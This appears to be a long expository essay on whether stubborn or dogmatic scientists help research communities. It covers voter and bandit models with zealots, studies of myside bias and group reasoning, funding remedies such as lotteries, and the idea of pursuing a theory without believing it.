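People who became unpersuadable during the simulation outnumbered the original dogmatists by about three and a half to one, and were slightly better per person at winning converts. Much of the resistance to change therefore came from people who had once been open-minded but had stopped hearing other views.

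In these simulations, people go by what their neighbours think, and the side with more dogmatists usually wins. Neither opinion is true or false, and nobody runs any trials, so the simulations can't show how often a recruiting holdout would mislead a community that tests its theories.

### Opinions instead of data

Physicists have studied the same problem in a simpler form, the voter model. Each person holds one of two opinions, and at every step one randomly chosen person copies a randomly chosen contact. Without holdouts, a finite group always ends in agreement. Physicists usually call people who never change their opinion zealots, but Serge Galam studied them in the 1990s as "biased individuals", according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025).

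A single zealot with no opponent eventually wins everybody over, whether or not she is right. *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) reports that the group also reaches agreement much faster than it would without her. In some other models, zealots who all hold the same opinion are certain to win only if there are enough of them. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) shows this for a version in which people are disproportionately drawn to the more common opinion.

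A group with zealots on both sides never agrees. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, found that when everyone can influence everyone else, the split of opinion matches the ratio of zealots on average. With two zealots for one opinion and one for the other, two-thirds of the population holds the first opinion on average, even if the population is very large.

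Mobilia and colleagues found that the number of zealots also determines how much opinion swings, while their share of the population hardly matters. With one zealot on each side, every split is equally likely in the long run, from almost everyone on one side to almost everyone on the other. With 16 on each side, the share holding either opinion typically stays within about nine percentage points of half. A few dozen zealots could therefore prevent a lasting majority among a million people.

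People in the voter model abandon their old opinion whenever they copy someone. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, studied a more general model in which people can also move only part of the way towards someone else's opinion. In one example, an open-minded person keeps meeting two stubborn people at random, one with opinion 0 and the other with opinion 1. Each time, her opinion moves halfway towards that person's. It never settles, and in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

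A person's position in the network also affects their opinion. In another example from Acemoglu and colleagues, four people stand in a line, with stubborn people holding opinions 0 and 1 at the ends. The two in the middle also keep changing their minds, but over time their opinions average one-third and two-thirds, each closer to the opinion of the stubborn neighbour. Acemoglu and colleagues proved more generally that if stubborn people with different opinions can influence everyone else, directly or through others, the rest never reach a consensus.

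In the bandit model, having a holdout on each theory guaranteed the right answer. The holdout for the worse theory publishes results that show it is worse, and her conviction influences no one. In the opinion models, she contributes only her conviction, which counts for as much as her rival's. Permanent holdouts therefore help through the trials they run, and a community that listens to their opinions instead disagrees endlessly.

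Some opinions do carry evidence. Zollman describes experiments in which people take turns guessing whether a bag holds more red or more blue marbles. Each person privately draws a few marbles and hears the earlier guesses, but doesn't see what anyone else drew. Suppose you draw two blue marbles and one red after three people have guessed red. The first person must have drawn mostly red, which at least cancels out your draw, and the second guess makes red more likely. So you guess red too, and nobody after you learns that you drew mostly blue. If everyone reasons like this, the whole group can be wrong even though the draws taken together point to the right answer.

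In the experiments, some people ignored the earlier guesses and relied on their own marbles. This helped the people after them, who learned something new about the bag. Someone determined to guess blue whatever she drew would have looked equally independent, but her guess would have contained no information about the bag.

Scientists usually exchange both data and opinions. *The Mix Matters* (Justin, Šešelja and colleagues) adds opinions to the bandit model by having researchers share their results and then their estimates. In some groups, researchers adjusted their estimates towards their colleagues', while in others they did not. When researchers worked only on the theory they considered more promising, the groups that did not adjust did better. When researchers also explored, adjusting did no harm.

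A likely explanation is that when scientists move towards each other's estimates, they lose the differences that keep both theories under test, and that exploration makes those differences unnecessary. Permanent holdouts on each theory would also keep both under test. Their colleagues could then perhaps safely take each other's opinions seriously, as long as they ignored the holdouts' opinions and still used their data. Justin and colleagues did not simulate this combination.

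## One-sided argument and group reasoning

Scientists exchange arguments as well as results and opinions, and an argument gives listeners reasons they can check for themselves. This suggests another way stubborn scientists could help a community. Each could look hard for the best case for her own view, and her colleagues could then decide whose case is better.

Myside bias is the tendency to find and favour arguments for one's own view. It is a form of confirmation bias, but it differs from the rule in Gabriel and O'Connor's main model, where researchers reject results they find surprising. Someone with myside bias may accept every result and still think mainly of reasons why the results support her view.

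### A theory of what reasoning is for

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. People depend on what others tell them but may be misled. A speaker whom nobody trusts can offer reasons, and listeners can then judge those instead of the speaker. If reasoning evolved for this purpose, a speaker should look mostly for points in her own favour, and listeners should be harder to satisfy than the speaker is.

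The theory predicts that biased people can reason well together if they argue one-sidedly, judge other people's arguments more carefully than their own, and change their minds when they hear a good one. Suppose two engineers disagree about why a bridge cracked. One looks for evidence of bad steel and the other for evidence of bad design. Neither has to investigate both, and each has a motive to look for flaws in the other's case. Mercier and Sperber think this is much more efficient than each person examining every possibility alone.

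Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, replied that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people later came to use it for reflective thinking and important decisions too. Whoever is right about evolution, the benefit to groups depends on how people argue now, which psychologists can test.

### How people treat their own arguments

Much of the evidence comes from a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10% of people working alone get this right. Many choose E and 4, the cards named in the rule, and then use reasoning to justify the choice.

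People do better when they want the rule to be false. In one experiment that Mercier and Sperber describe, the rule was that every member of some group had a certain trait. When the trait was negative and the group was the participants' own, more than half of them solved the problem, compared with fewer than 20% in the other conditions.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people judge an argument differently when they think it is someone else's. They asked 237 people to solve five logic problems online and justify each answer. Everyone then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and an argument for a different one, supposedly from another participant. On one problem, the experimenters secretly presented each person's own argument as another participant's and a different answer as the person's own.

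About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument, and 58% did so in a second experiment with 174 people. They were more likely to reject it if it supported a wrong answer:

| | Rejected their own argument for a wrong answer | Rejected their own argument for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 66% | 41% |
| Second experiment | 69% | 43% |

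In the second experiment, people also gave a quick answer before writing a justification. Writing the justification led 13% of those with the right answer and 17% of those with a wrong answer to change it. So people rarely noticed a bad argument while producing it, but often noticed one when they thought it was someone else's.

Some participants may have rejected the argument only to defend the answer they believed was theirs, so the overall rejection rates probably exaggerate how critically people listen. The difference in rejection rates between arguments for right and wrong answers is better evidence, because loyalty alone would make people reject both equally often. Discover's article on the experiments, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, adds that people who missed the swap may not have been paying much attention. Those who noticed had done better on the problems, so the results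 may not apply to the most careful reasoners. About four in ten people also rejected a sound argument of their own, which is worrying.

### Why groups find the right answer

In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 70% to 80% of people solved the Wason task when they discussed it in small groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites two later comparisons with smaller gains. The share of people who solved the task rose from 9% alone to 50% in groups in one comparison, and from 20% to 63% in the other.

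Copying the best member cannot fully explain these groups' success rate of 70% or more. If one person in ten can solve the task alone, a random group of five includes such a person only about 41% of the time, so some groups must have found an answer that none of their members started with.

But groups might also follow whoever sounds most confident. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier used another puzzle to separate this effect from that of good arguments. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it's impossible to tell. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

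In one experiment, 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer read a short argument for the right one, based on what an earlier participant had written. Although the argument came with no sign of confidence or authority, 39% changed their minds. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle was persuaded by an argument for the wrong answer.

In another experiment, students tried the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the 22 groups analysed, at least one member had started with the right answer, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of them, a single person persuaded colleagues who all agreed on the wrong answer. In four of the 11, the members who started with the right answer were not the most confident. Afterwards, 39% of the students could solve two new versions alone, which means many had learned from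 the discussion.

Hearing other people's reasons changes people's minds much more effectively than seeing their answers. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that the right answer to a puzzle spread through large groups when people could discuss the puzzle, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

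People can also learn to solve reasoning problems by competing rather than arguing. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007) reports experiments in which people who competed in auctions based on the Wason task learned as much as people who worked on it in ordinary groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to pooled information and to feedback about which choices paid off.

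### How scientists judge unwelcome findings

Scientists often care a great deal about their theories, and people seem to judge arguments much less fairly when they already have a strong opinion. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with nearly identical methods and opposite conclusions. Each side thought the study that contradicted its view was much more poorly done. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, think of more objections, and judge them weaker. Expertise may not help, as Mercier and Sperber cite research on politics in which the most knowledgeable people became polarized most easily because they could think of more counterarguments.

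Several experiments suggest that scientists do the same. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 journal reviewers to assess manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical perspective. In 1993 Jonathan Koehler found that both science graduate students and practising scientists rated studies higher in quality if they agreed with the conclusions. The effect was larger for general judgements of quality than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010), in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, reported further evidence of this bias in psychology.

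Biased people still take quality into account. Kares, Vesper and colleagues gave 723 psychology undergraduates summaries of fictional studies that varied in political slant and rigour. The students, who leaned left, found studies that suited their politics more credible, but rigour also strongly affected their ratings.

Some of the difference may also be reasonable, as Koehler pointed out. Suppose a scientist is 90% sure that a drug works. She believes that half of all studies are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest are no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, a study that favours the drug has a 62% chance of being sound, and one that counts against it has only a 26% chance. She therefore has a reason to suspect a hidden flaw in the unwelcome study. But this doesn't justify marking the same method differently depending on the result when she can read a full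 description of the method, as Mahoney's reviewers could.

Mercier and Sperber reply that people in experiments like the one on the death penalty are producing arguments to defend an opinion they already hold, rather than evaluating the evidence. Their theory predicts fair judgement only from an audience that wants to be well informed. They may be right, but the scientists who know enough to judge a dispute have often taken a side in it. So the division of labour seems to need competent people with no stake in the outcome, as Rowbottom's community of dogmatists did.

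### Mandevillian intelligence

In 2018 the cognitive scientist Paul Smart introduced the term "Mandevillian intelligence" for cases where individuals' intellectual faults help their group perform well. He named it after Bernard Mandeville, who argued in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714) that private vices such as greed and vanity make a society prosperous. Confirmation bias is one of Smart's examples. The term covers people who keep testing an unpopular theory as well as people who argue for one.

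The philosopher Uwe Peters applied the idea to science in *Illegitimate Values, Confirmation Bias, and Mandevillian Cognition in Science*. Many philosophers think that a scientist's values are illegitimate when they push her towards a conclusion she chose in advance. Peters replied that such values can make a community more reliable even while distorting the individual's thinking, so a rule against them rests on too narrow a view of how science works.

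Peters does not think the benefits of debate fully explain why confirmation bias evolved. In *What Is the Function of Confirmation Bias?* he suggests that it also helps people make their beliefs about each other come true. A teacher who goes on believing in a struggling student, for example, may help the student succeed. This benefit wouldn't extend to most of natural science, since a scientist's belief that bacteria live in the stomach does not affect whether they do.

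The Mandevillian argument works only if people's biases favour different answers. Even then, it shows at most that a group needs somebody to make the case for each answer. A scientist could do this as part of her job, like a defence lawyer, without being biased herself.

### When discussion does not help

In a later review, Mercier concludes that discussion produces better results when opinions conflict more. If everyone agrees, each person can add a reason for the shared view and nobody challenges it, so the group tends to become more confident without learning whether it is right.

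Massolo and colleagues found a possible example among 239 Argentinian students, who judged whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. Groups did slightly better than individuals overall, but worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, judging 50% of them correctly compared with about 61% for individuals. One such argument had the premises that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and concluded that some writers are not famous. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Probably nobody looked hard for a counterexample because everyone already believed the conclusion.

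Discussion also helps less when nobody can show which answer is right. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that one person with the right answer to a logical or mathematical problem can often persuade the group. On questions of judgement, the group usually adopts an answer that about two-thirds of its members already favour.

Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), tested whether groups treat a logic problem like a question of judgement when its subject is divisive. They concluded that groups adopted the right answer on factual problems but tended to adopt the majority's answer on problems about abortion. Their figures support this less clearly. When only one member had the right answer beforehand, the group adopted it in 27% of cases on the factual problems and in 7 of 17 cases (41%) on abortion. The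 problems had only two possible answers, so some of these lone members may have guessed correctly and had no good argument to offer. Also, 92% of the students in the abortion study supported abortion rights, so most groups had nobody on the other side.

Many scientific disputes begin as questions of judgement, and the right answer can be demonstrated only as evidence accumulates. Until then, personal influence may matter more than the quality of the arguments. Trouche, Sander and Mercier cite a study of pairs solving easy mathematical problems. Pairs adopted the more confident member's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in 7 of the 12 where it was wrong. In another study they cite, people who were alone in having the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it. Differences in rank could easily have the same effect in a laboratory, where a student may hesitate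 to correct the professor who will write her reference.

### Better arguments and more evidence

Even an ideal discussion would not have stopped the four medical researchers in the earlier example from giving up the better treatment after two unlucky experiments. None of them had reasoned badly. The evidence they shared favoured the old treatment, so the best argument available did too. Discussion can help people make better use of what they know, but when two theories differ by one success in a thousand, people need more trials to find out which is better.

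The two mechanisms therefore require different kinds of stubbornness. In Mercier and Sperber's account, advocates search one-sidedly for arguments but give in when they hear a better one. In the bandit model, someone has to keep testing the better theory even when the evidence so far favors her colleagues' argument.

Still, one-sided argument can lead to more testing. A scientist who wants to rescue her theory may notice that an experiment that counts against it used too low a dose, which gives her colleagues a reason to repeat it with a higher one. Supporters of the worse theory will find similar faults in the experiments that count against them. Often scientists can learn whether an objection is sound only by running the new experiment.

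## The costs of stubbornness and when it pays

A stubborn researcher doesn't know whether she is defending the better theory or the worse one. The stubbornness that keeps her from dropping a good theory after unlucky results also keeps her from adopting a good theory when its results come in. For strong priors, one can calculate how much a given amount of protection against unlucky results delays the adoption of a good theory.

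### The price of protection

Suppose everyone knows the worse theory's success rate, t. A researcher's belief about the better theory's success rate has mean m and weight W. If m is above t, she works on the better theory until it has W × (m − t) fewer successes than a rate of t would have produced. If m is below t, she avoids it until it has W × (t − m) more successes than that rate would have produced. Doubling W doubles both gaps.

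The table compares two researchers who start equally far from t, one above it and one below. The success rates are 0.5 and 0.499, and the figures are approximate.

| Barrier, in successes | Chance that a lone supporter of the better theory ever abandons it | Average number of trials needed to win over the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 49% | 90,000 |
| 180 | 24% | 180,000 |
| 360 | 6% | 360,000 |
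| 720 | 0.3% | 720,000 |

Each halving of the risk requires about 90,000 more trials. If the gap between the theories were ten times as large, each halving would require only about 900.

The delay also harms people outside the field. Suppose doctors follow a researcher who has a barrier of 490 successes against the better treatment, and give ten patients the worse treatment for each single-patient trial of the better one. If the better treatment cures one more patient in a thousand, persuading her takes 490,000 trials on average. Meanwhile, 4.9 million patients receive the worse treatment, and 4,900 of them miss a cure. If the better treatment cures one more patient in ten, persuading her takes only 4,900 trials and 49,000 patients receive the worse treatment, but 4,900 of them still miss a cure.

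Stubbornness does as much harm on easy problems as on hard ones, but it helps only on the hard ones. When the gap between treatments is one patient in ten, the problem is easy, and an open-minded community would hardly ever settle on the worse treatment anyway.

Disagreement may also outlast its usefulness, as it does in polarized communities, and outsiders can exploit it. The tobacco industry paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. Holman and Bruner later pointed out that if scientists use a variety of methods, industry can influence research without corrupting anyone, by funding those whose methods tend to produce convenient results. A sincere holdout can be useful to a company long after her colleagues have learned all they can from her, because the company can cite her as proof that the experts disagree.

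### The difficulty condition

Rosenstock and colleagues examined when the benefits of slower learning outweigh its drawbacks. They compared the cycle with the complete network while varying the gap between the theories, the number of trials per round and the size of the group, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. The table shows their results for groups of ten in which each member ran 1,000 trials a round. For comparison, it also gives the number of trials needed to reduce the standard error of a measured success rate to half the gap.

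| Gap between the success rates | Trials needed | Rounds this takes if all ten test the theory | Advantage of the cycle over the complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 100 | Largest of the three |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | Less than 2 percentage points |
| 0.025 | 1,600 | Less than 1 | None |

The cycle network's advantage grew when researchers ran fewer trials per round and shrank as groups became larger. So slower learning helps when the options are close in quality, data are scarce and the group is small. In other conditions, removing links only delayed agreement.

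These simulations removed links instead of making anyone stubborn, but the condition probably applies to stubbornness too. Gabriel and O'Connor found that confirmation bias could do little to help groups on easier problems. Carlos Santana found that stubbornness made little difference in his simulations when there were few theories or each experiment was very informative.

A community probably can't tell in time whether its problem is hard enough for stubbornness to help. It knows roughly how many people it has and how much data they produce, but not how large the gap between the theories is. By the time it had enough data to measure a small gap, it would probably know which theory was better.

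Researchers can work out which differences their data could hide. If they test each of two treatments on 200 patients, and each treatment works about half the time, the standard error of the difference is five percentage points. A treatment that is truly five points better will then look worse about one time in six. Many fields have no more data than this, so their results can be misleading even when the theories are further apart than in Zollman's model. A five-point difference also matters far more to patients than the model's difference of one cure in a thousand.

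### Whether such models can support advice

Frey and Šešelja argue that highly idealized models of science are useful for exploring ideas but do not yet justify advice to real scientists. They borrow a joke from the economist Paul Pfleiderer about a model of drinking that leaves out liver disease, drunk driving and lost jobs. The model's assumptions imply that people should drink during all their waking hours, but this conclusion is useless as advice because the assumptions omit those harms.

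Before trusting a model, Frey and Šešelja want to know whether its result holds when its parameter values and simplifying assumptions change. They also want modellers to base those values on real cases. Rosenstock and colleagues varied the parameter values in Zollman's model, and Frey and Šešelja tested its assumptions by adding inertia, criticism and changing success rates.

Šešelja (2022) argues in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models* that a new model usually shows only that something is logically possible, and that later tests can show under what circumstances it would happen. In Zollman's case, wide sharing of results can make a community abandon the better theory if the problem is difficult, work on one theory reveals nothing about its rival, and there is no other source of diversity, such as researchers who stick to their hypotheses. Šešelja expects there may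 be further conditions.

Šešelja reports that Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman take a less demanding view, that plausibility arguments and simplified historical cases can be enough when a model is meant only to show that something is possible. But advice requires more than a possibility. Slower switching can prevent lock-in in several quite different models, which is a reason to take the mechanism seriously. The amount of stubbornness that helps differs between models, though, and none of them establishes how stubborn scientists in a real field should be.

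### Individual and group rationality

Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, in *The Independence Thesis*, made the general claim that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals can form a rational one. If both parts are true, rules for individual scientists do not settle what rules a community should have, or the reverse. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues set out four criteria of rationality and proved both parts of the thesis under these criteria.

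A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 helps to explain the first part. Under the theorem, someone who has to make a decision should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence first. Let E[U(a)] be the expected value of action a. If she decides now, she can get max E[U(a)], the value of the action that looks best. If she will first see evidence e, she can expect the average of max E[U(a) | e] over all possible e. For every e, the action that looks best after seeing it is at least as good, given e, as the one she would have chosen without looking. The average is therefore at least as high as max E[U(a)], and it is higher if some possible evidence would improve her choice.

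Researcher D from the earlier medical example starts with a probability of 0.66 that the new treatment is better. Suppose using it gains one unit if it is better and loses one if it is worse, while the old treatment gives zero. If she decides without evidence, she uses the new treatment, and her expected gain is 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. If she first sees the results of two experiments, there is a 23% chance that both will be disappointing, in which case she switches to the old treatment. Being able to switch raises her expected gain to about 0.337.

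The theorem assumes the evidence costs nothing, she updates by Bayes' rule, and looking at the evidence affects only her own decision. In a research community, her decision also determines what her colleagues learn. When D switches, she makes the best choice for her next patient, but her colleagues lose the experiment that might have corrected them all.

Good's theorem does not count against strong priors, because researchers who have them still use all the evidence they see. Researchers with confirmation bias throw away free evidence, so by their own standards they should expect to decide no better, and usually worse, than if they had used it. If their community benefits anyway, that is an example of the second part of the thesis.

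Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept that, in theory, irrational people can form a rational group, but they urge scepticism about claims to have found a real case. One of their examples is the information cascade, the kind of copying seen in the marble experiments. They suggest treating it as a problem of cooperation. Someone who reports her own draw instead of copying may then be acting sensibly for the group, even if she is more likely to guess wrong. Stubborn scientists might also have good reasons, such as wanting to finish a test that others will rely on.

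### Santana's case against deliberate stubbornness

Santana argued in 2021 that research communities can get much of the benefit of stubbornness with less harm. He was replying to philosophers who think ambition or pride helps science by keeping scientists attached to unpopular theories. A scientist who keeps defending a theory for strategic reasons after the evidence has turned against it may have to mislead her colleagues about what she believes or deceive herself. Santana compares this to noble lying and thinks science would be better without it.

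He also doubts that science needs people to disagree on purpose. Scientists already read more papers by people they know and go to conferences with people who share their approach. The resulting camps have their own drawbacks, but they would be hard to get rid of, and they may already provide enough diversity.

Santana's simulation includes this kind of uneven communication. Researchers start with random degrees of belief in several theories, run experiments, and influence each other's opinions, especially when they work on the same theory. Some are "mules", who deliberately favour theories that few others are working on. A mule divides her degree of belief in each theory by a logarithm of the number of researchers already working on it, and chooses the theory with the highest result.

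Suppose a mule gives theory A a probability of 50% and theory B 30%, and that 20 people work on A and three on B. Using natural logarithms, A scores 0.50/3.00 = 0.17 and B scores 0.30/1.10 = 0.27, so she works on B. If new evidence moves her to 70% for A and 10% for B, the scores become 0.23 and 0.09, and she switches to A. Even without new evidence, she would switch if B became as crowded as A.

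Santana concludes that if stubbornness is valuable in science, it still involves a willingness to change one's mind. The mule, for example, resists the majority but keeps responding to the evidence, so she eventually abandons a theory that keeps failing. A permanent holdout would stay with B in both cases.

### Funders, lotteries and protected laboratories

A gambler can avoid lock-in by occasionally trying the machine that looks worse, less often as she learns more. A research community could do the same if someone arranged it. The philosophers Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor compared ways of arranging this and preferred them to encouraging stubbornness, which they considered risky and hard to control.

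Funders could give most of their money to the most promising theories and reserve a small share for the others, as Kummerfeld and Zollman suggested. Funders could raise the share when a mistake would be serious and lower it when a quick answer matters more. Unlike a strong prior, the reserved share does not depend on anyone's attachment to a theory.

A group that models societies on computers can change topics easily, but a brain-imaging laboratory may need new equipment and years of retraining. Where switching is hard, it makes more sense to protect a few laboratories that already work on the less popular theory, for instance with long grants. Their members are less likely to make a celebrated discovery, and they take that risk for everyone else's benefit, so it seems fair to compensate them.

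Lotteries are useful when experts disagree about which projects are promising, or when reviewers prefer safe and familiar ones. In a typical proposal, reviewers reject the clearly weak applications, perhaps fund a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. They can also weight the draw toward applications they prefer. Suppose a funder awards ten grants a year, and each has a 20% chance of going to the less popular theory. That theory will get nothing about one year in nine, but the chance of getting nothing three years running is about 0.1%, so a bad year doesn't lead to permanent neglect. Reserving a share of the grants for the theory would also prevent the one bad year, but somebody would have to decide which theories deserve a share.

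Communities can also separate people for a limited time. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope, which produced the first image of a black hole, made their images in isolation before comparing them, so one team's mistake couldn't influence the others. The isolation protected the independence of their tests rather than the survival of rival theories, but unlike most stubbornness, it had a fixed end.

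### Different standards

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* notes that in the models it reviews, people agree about how good a solution is. Scientists often disagree about this. For example, some climate modellers want to predict global averages, while others want to simulate one region. In *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, Michelini and Osorio (2025) simulated scientists with different but equally legitimate standards, an idea close to Kuhn's 1977 argument.

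In the main setting, 30 scientists search for good combinations of ten components, and the value of each component depends on five others. For each possible arrangement of a component and the five that affect it, there is some chance that the scientists rate it differently. When that chance was about 30% or more, fully connected groups with diverse standards did better than groups with shared standards, even when those groups had the advantage of a sparse network. The diverse groups were behind for roughly the first 30 to 40 of 150 steps.

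Success required scientists to share everything they tried, including approaches they did not want to use themselves, because one scientist would discard an approach that another found excellent. Real scientists have little reason to publish work they consider a failure, so a community would probably have to reward them for doing so.

Michelini and Osorio measured success by how well each scientist's approach met her own standards. When they judged everyone by one scientist's standards, diverse groups never did better than uniform ones. Different standards may therefore help a field with many legitimate goals, but the model provides no support for them when everyone is asking which of two drugs cures more people. It also contains no misleading data, so it doesn't test Kuhn's suggestion that varied judgement could protect a theory from bad luck.

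### Communities without a coordinator

Defenders of stubbornness can reply that most of these remedies need someone to run them, and many research communities have nobody who could. Scientists largely choose their own topics, and their money often comes from many sources with different aims. In the United States, businesses fund 72% of research and development and carry out 75% of it. Even a single powerful funder may not know about all the relevant work, and may be misled by the same unlucky results as everyone else. Under medical ethics, doctors should normally enrol patients in a trial only when it is uncertain which treatment is better, so a funder cannot simply order a trial of a treatment that nearly everyone thinks is worse.

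Stubborn scientists have the advantage that they can act without waiting for a funder's plan. But without a coordinator, nobody ensures that a community has the right number of them or that they work on different theories. Stubborn scientists still need salaries and laboratories, so a field whose funders all support the leading theory may lose its holdouts however determined they are.

Santana's mules need less organization, because each can estimate from journals and conferences how many scientists are working on a theory, and move when the numbers change. But if everyone else follows the evidence to the leading theory, a mule may give up better career prospects to do work that benefits the whole community. Unless a funder compensates mules, the community has to rely on people willing to make that sacrifice.

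## Pursuing a theory without believing it

A researcher can keep working on an unpopular theory without being stubborn about whether it is true. She may think it is probably wrong but still believe that somebody should test it. If enough scientists did this, a community could keep testing the better theory after a run of misleading results, even though everyone's beliefs followed the evidence.

### Pursuit and acceptance

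In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it. He wrote about research traditions, families of theories that share basic assumptions and methods. Accepting a tradition means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means working to develop it. Laudan thought scientists should accept the tradition that has been most effective at solving problems. He considered it rational to pursue a tradition that is progressing faster than its rivals, according to von Eckardt's *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990).

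Suppose an old tradition has solved 60 equally important problems, two of them in the last ten years. A new tradition has solved ten, eight of them in the same period. On Laudan's view, a scientist could reasonably accept the old tradition and spend her time on the new one.

This rule does little to help a theory that everyone has dropped, because nobody is making progress on it. Justin and colleagues suggest adapting the rule to the bandit model by having researchers work on the theory whose success rate has grown the most. But once a community is locked into the worse theory, its estimate for the better one no longer changes, so this version wouldn't bring anyone back to it.

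Later philosophers looked for signs of promise that don't depend on recent progress. Fleisher draws on this work in *A Defense of Endorsement*. A theory may be promising because scientists can test it, or because it suggests new research. One of his examples, taken from L. A. Whitt, is John Dalton's atomic theory. Chemists could picture atoms as pieces of shot or billiard balls, and these analogies helped them develop the theory.

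Fleisher also counts social reasons for pursuing a theory, such as that few people are working on it or that the field may be about to agree too early. These reasons are not evidence that the theory is true. If everyone else has left a theory, that may be a good reason to work on it, but it is also some reason to doubt it.

Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer applied a similar standard to the bacterial explanation of ulcers. Šešelja (2026) explains in *Scientific Disagreements* that in the 1950s the theory still offered researchers guidance on how to develop and defend it. The 1954 study that turned most gastroenterologists against it used a method that scientists already knew to be unreliable. One can therefore argue that some researchers should have kept investigating bacteria, without arguing that they should have believed the theory.

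### An unlikely theory that deserves effort

Suppose theory A has an 80% chance of being right and theory B has a 10% chance. A laboratory that spends a year on the right theory has a 20% chance of finding a treatment, which would help 1,000 people. A year's work on either theory costs a million dollars. If nobody else is working on either theory, a year on A will help 0.8 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 160 people on average, and a year on B will help 20.

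Here is how these figures change if B is neglected, cheap to test or especially valuable if true:

| Situation | People helped per million dollars by one more laboratory on A | People helped per million dollars by one more laboratory on B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is working on either theory | 160 | 20 |
| Ten laboratories are already working on A | 17 | 20 |
| A year's work on B costs a tenth as much | 160 | 200 |
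| A treatment based on B would help ten times as many people | 160 | 200 |

When ten laboratories are already working on A, an eleventh makes a difference only if all the others fail. If A is right, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. B is only one-eighth as likely as A to be right, but any one of the three changes makes it the better choice, even for a laboratory that doesn't believe it.

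A scientist can also use this calculation to decide when to stop pursuing a theory. Suppose a treatment based on B would help ten times as many people as one based on A, and a laboratory has spent a year on B without success. The probability that B is right falls to about 8%, which makes the two theories equally worth pursuing. After a second failed year, A is the better choice. Lakatos couldn't give a deadline like this, though real scientists rarely know the numbers needed to calculate one.

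The same reasoning applies to lock-in. Suppose a community has abandoned the better theory after 490 successes in 1,000 trials, and knows that the worse one succeeds 49.9% of the time. If researchers started with weak priors, they should still think there is about a 28% chance that the abandoned theory is better. Their beliefs are reasonable, but they get stuck because each of them works only on the theory she thinks is probably better. A few people who worked on the abandoned theory, while still giving it only a 28% chance, could correct the mistake.

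### Endorsement

Pursuing a theory for years usually means defending it. In *Rational Endorsement* (2018), Fleisher imagines an entomologist named Ellie who studies a brightly coloured moth from Madagascar. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous, and Ellie agrees that this is more likely. But few people are studying whether the moths use their colours to signal to each other, so she decides to work on that. She defends the signalling theory in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, but outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

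Fleisher uses the term "endorsement" for the attitude of a scientist who pursues a theory without having to believe it. She argues for the theory, plans her research around it, and sticks with it when she meets objections. She must not know that it is false, and her aim must be to help the field learn more. Her commitment applies only within her field, so if she had to bet on the theory, she would go by her own estimate of how likely it is to be true.

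Fleisher also describes how a scientist could choose which theory to endorse by considering how likely each theory is to be true, how much it would explain, and how much her own work would add. Fleisher takes this last idea from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who assumes, as Kitcher did, that each new person usually adds less to a project than the one before.

To make a scientist's commitment last, Fleisher adds a bonus for the theory she already endorses. She switches only when a rival is better by more than the bonus, so it works much like the margin in Frey and Šešelja's simulations. Fleisher wants the bonus to outweigh even a significant drop in the theory's probability. But the general case for endorsement doesn't determine how long she should persist, which depends on the size of the bonus.

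Critics have called endorsement spineless and insincere. A philosopher might defend a theory in a conference talk and then admit over drinks that she gives it a 40% chance of being right. Fleisher replies that a conference audience knows that a speaker answering an open question is arguing for a position, and doesn't expect to believe her on her word alone. The audience does expect her to believe what she says when she reports the results of an experiment.

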